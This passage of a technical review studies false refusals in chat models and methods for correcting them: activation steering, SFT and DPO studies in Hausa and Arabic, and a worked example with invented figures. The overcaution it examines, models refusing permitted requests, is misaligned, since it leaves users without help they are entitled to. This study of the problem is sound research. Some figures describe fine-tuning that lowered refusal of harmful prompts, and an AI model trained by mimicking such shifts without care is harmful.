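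Sometimes a model already separates harmful prompts from harmless ones but doesn't act on the difference. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) found this in models that failed to refuse harmful requests, the opposite of refusing harmless ones. Three chat models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten widely used languages but only 43.9% in six languages with little training data. Yet a direction in the activations, learned from the first group of languages, still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones in the second. The scores had shifted downward, so fewer reached the level that leads to a refusal.

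One method reset the threshold using 32 examples of each kind, then added or removed this direction while the model wrote. Without changing any weights, it widened the gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. A similar check can show whether correcting an entrenched refusal requires the model to learn new features or only to use the ones it has.

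### DPO on Hausa and Arabic models

Two studies applied likelihood fine-tuning and then DPO, and measured refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Their pairs differed in an important way:

| Study | Pairs on harmful prompts | Pairs on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa, 3,000 human-corrected pairs | A refusal over a harmful answer | None |
| Hausa, 7,000 machine-translated pairs | The better of two safe answers | None |
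| Arabic, first version | A refusal over a harmful answer | The better of two helpful answers |
| Arabic, second version | A refusal over a harmful answer | A helpful answer over a refusal |

Only the second Arabic version directly penalises refusing a harmless request.

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in Hausa, either on the human-corrected data alone or on all 10,000 examples. Gemini judged the responses to 200 harmless and 500 harmful prompts. The last two columns run from 0 to 1, with half credit for a partly helpful answer or medium quality:

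| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness | Language quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

DPO appears to have removed most false refusals, but the 100% refusal rate on harmful prompts throughout doesn't show that it kept every correct one. The judge counted any harmless response as safe, so even the untrained model scored 100%. When asked in Hausa how to steal candles from a shop, both DPO models produced garbled text about the shop without refusing. Training with DPO on all 10,000 examples cut false refusals by more than half but also lowered the helpfulness score.

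Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the loss of quality to DPO's objective, which rewards a relative preference and gives no direct incentive for fluent Hausa. That doesn't explain the drop in false refusals. The human-corrected pairs reward refusing and include no harmless prompts, so DPO should, if anything, have made the model refuse more.

Both DPO models ended up close to the untrained model on every measure, and all three answered one short Hausa question in Chinese. DPO may have undone much of the fine-tuning. The same pattern would appear if the fine-tuned weights had been missing when the DPO stage or its evaluation began, and the paper reports no check that rules this out. The result is weak evidence that preference pairs correct entrenched refusals.

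*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* is a larger test, with 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts. The researchers fine-tuned each model on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers, then applied DPO for one epoch to 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless pairs. Each cell of the following table gives the share of harmless prompts refused, then the share of harmful prompts refused. DPO used the second version of the pairs.

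| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4% / 86.2% | 16.5% / 92.3% | 16.3% / 88.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% / 79.6% | 22.0% / 92.8% | 31.3% / 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5% / 71.1% | 22.6% / 92.8% | 17.9% / 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% / 69.9% | 18.6% / 92.4% | 13.7% / 89.5% |

DPO reduced refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts in three models and increased both in Llama. The log-odds of refusing a harmful prompt minus those of refusing a harmless one measure how well a model tells the two apart, because this difference stays the same when all log-odds rise or fall equally. Likelihood fine-tuning increased the difference in all four models, from 3.2–3.5 to 3.8–4.1. After DPO it was 3.6 in ALLaM, 4.0 in Llama, 3.3 in Qwen 3B and 4.0 in Qwen 7B. Compared with likelihood fine-tuning, DPO made two models worse at separating the prompts, left one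 unchanged and slightly improved one.

This comparison is somewhat biased toward likelihood fine-tuning, because the researchers used the test results to choose its best mixture for each model. But it is consistent with DPO mainly changing how readily the models refuse.

The two versions of the pairs gave nearly the same results. In matched runs, switching to pairs that prefer helpful answers over refusals changed the refusal rate on harmless prompts by −1.0, −0.9, +0.1 and +3.0 points, with the 3-point increase in Llama. The harmless prompts came from a general Arabic preference collection, and the paper does not describe selecting prompts that the models refused. The models probably already answered most of them, so refusals were already unlikely and making them less likely taught the models little. Pairs built from a model's actual false refusals might work better.

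The researchers trained Llama twice with DPO on the first version of the pairs, with the data files in a different order each time. After the "benign-first" run, Llama refused 29.5% of harmless prompts and 94.9% of harmful ones. After the "harmful-first" run, it refused 74.8% of harmless prompts and 89.3% of harmful ones, so it had largely lost the ability to tell the two apart. The training software reshuffled the data, so the file order may not have caused the difference. With only one run per order, the result mainly shows that DPO can be unstable at ordinary settings. *Unintentional Unalignment* had found the opposite failure, in which DPO on refusal pairs made models refuse far less.

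Likelihood fine-tuning can fail just as badly when the data is one-sided. In the Arabic study, training on refusals alone made three of the five models refuse at least 96% of harmless prompts after 10 updates, and both Qwen models refuse more than 80% within 30. The loss was clearly able to change the models' behaviour. For ALLaM, reducing refusals from 30% to 5% of the training mixture lowered the refusal rate from 28.1% to 17.7% on harmless prompts, but only from 94.7% to 92.4% on harmful ones.

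### A worked choice for one entrenched refusal

Suppose a chat model refuses the question "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?", which Lu and colleagues use as an example of a harmless question that resembles a harmful one. The figures below are invented, but each step draws on the evidence above.

The developer first checks the label by having two people read the question against the written policy, without seeing the model's response. Both agree that planning layoffs is allowed. If they had disagreed, the developer would need to clarify the policy before any training.

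The developer next adds up the probability of all common refusal openings. On the original wording the total is 99.9%, which leaves 0.1% for all other openings, a surprisal of 6.9 nats. On ten paraphrases the total ranges from 97% to 99.9%, so the refusal is entrenched. If the model had refused only one wording, training on a few paraphrases with answers might have been enough to correct it.

Training also needs a good answer to this question, but the model answers it too rarely for the developer to get one by sampling. The developer instead asks how companies usually plan redundancies, which the model answers well. A person checks and adapts that answer, and the developer uses the result, which stays close to the model's own wording, as the target for the original question.

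The developer then compares middle-layer activations to find harmful prompts that the model represents similarly. One of them is "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?", also from Lu and colleagues. The search yields 300 harmful prompts, and the developer collects 300 harmless look-alikes. The developer trains on a third of each group and keeps the rest for testing. A linear classifier on the activations separates the two groups fairly well, so the model has features it can use to tell them apart.

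Likelihood fine-tuning is the sensible first attempt. It needs no rejected outputs, and it moved the average refusal margin past zero in all three of Chen and colleagues' models. The training mixture contains the look-alikes with answers, the similar harmful prompts with refusals, and a larger number of ordinary requests. At every checkpoint the developer records the opening log-odds on both groups, and what happens to them decides the next step:

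| Finding during likelihood fine-tuning | Next step |
|---|---|
| Refusal log-odds on the look-alikes are still falling | Continue with the same loss |
| They fall equally on the harmful prompts | Add more of those prompts, with refusals |
| They have levelled off, and the classifier separates the groups | Add preference pairs |
| They have levelled off, and the classifier fails | Try a contrastive stage, or collect more varied examples |

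If they level off while the model still refuses many look-alikes, the developer makes a pair for each of these prompts, with the checked answer as the chosen output and the model's own refusal as the rejected one. For the similar harmful prompts, the refusal is the chosen output. Without these pairs, the easiest way to lower the loss would be to stop refusing altogether. Cutting both outputs to their first sentence or two puts more of the loss on the opening and keeps the lengths similar. Adding a likelihood term on the full answer helps protect its quality, which the Hausa models lost. As a control, the developer continues likelihood fine-tuning on a second copy of the model for the same number of updates. DT-Guard's recovery on XSTest lacked such a control.

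Before looking at the results, the developer decides that the model must refuse at least 190 of the 200 harmful test prompts. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* recommends this order, because otherwise it is easy to choose a target that suits the favourite candidate. The results might be:

| Candidate | Look-alikes refused, of 200 | Harmful prompts refused, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 120 | 196 |
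| SFT | 40 | 194 |
| SFT, continued | 30 | 193 |
| SFT, then pairs | 16 | 182 |

The developer should choose continued fine-tuning here. Training on preference pairs corrected 14 more false refusals, but it also made the model answer 11 more harmful requests, which violates the requirement. The difference in log-odds between the two groups is also smaller with pairs (4.8 compared with 5.1), so the extra corrections probably came from a general shift toward answering. Pairs could be the better choice if the results were different.

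People should also read a sample of the responses, because a model can stop refusing and still give poor answers. After Chen and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B, three annotators rated its responses to 200 look-alikes. They counted 21.5% as refusals, but only 66.5% as both helpful and correct. Automatic judges can also miss refusals. In a human check of the Arabic results, the judge labeled 16.7% of responses to harmless prompts as refusals, while people labeled 23.3% as refusals.

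The test prompts should cover users' languages and writing styles. In the Arabic study, the fine-tuned Llama refused 57.1% of harmless prompts in Arabic written in Latin letters, up from 49.6% before training. The test should also include disguised harmful requests, such as role play or encoded text, since two models with the same refusal rate on plain requests may differ on these. If the developer tests several rounds of candidates on the same 400 prompts, the winner's score will be somewhat too good, so the final estimate should use a fresh set of prompts.
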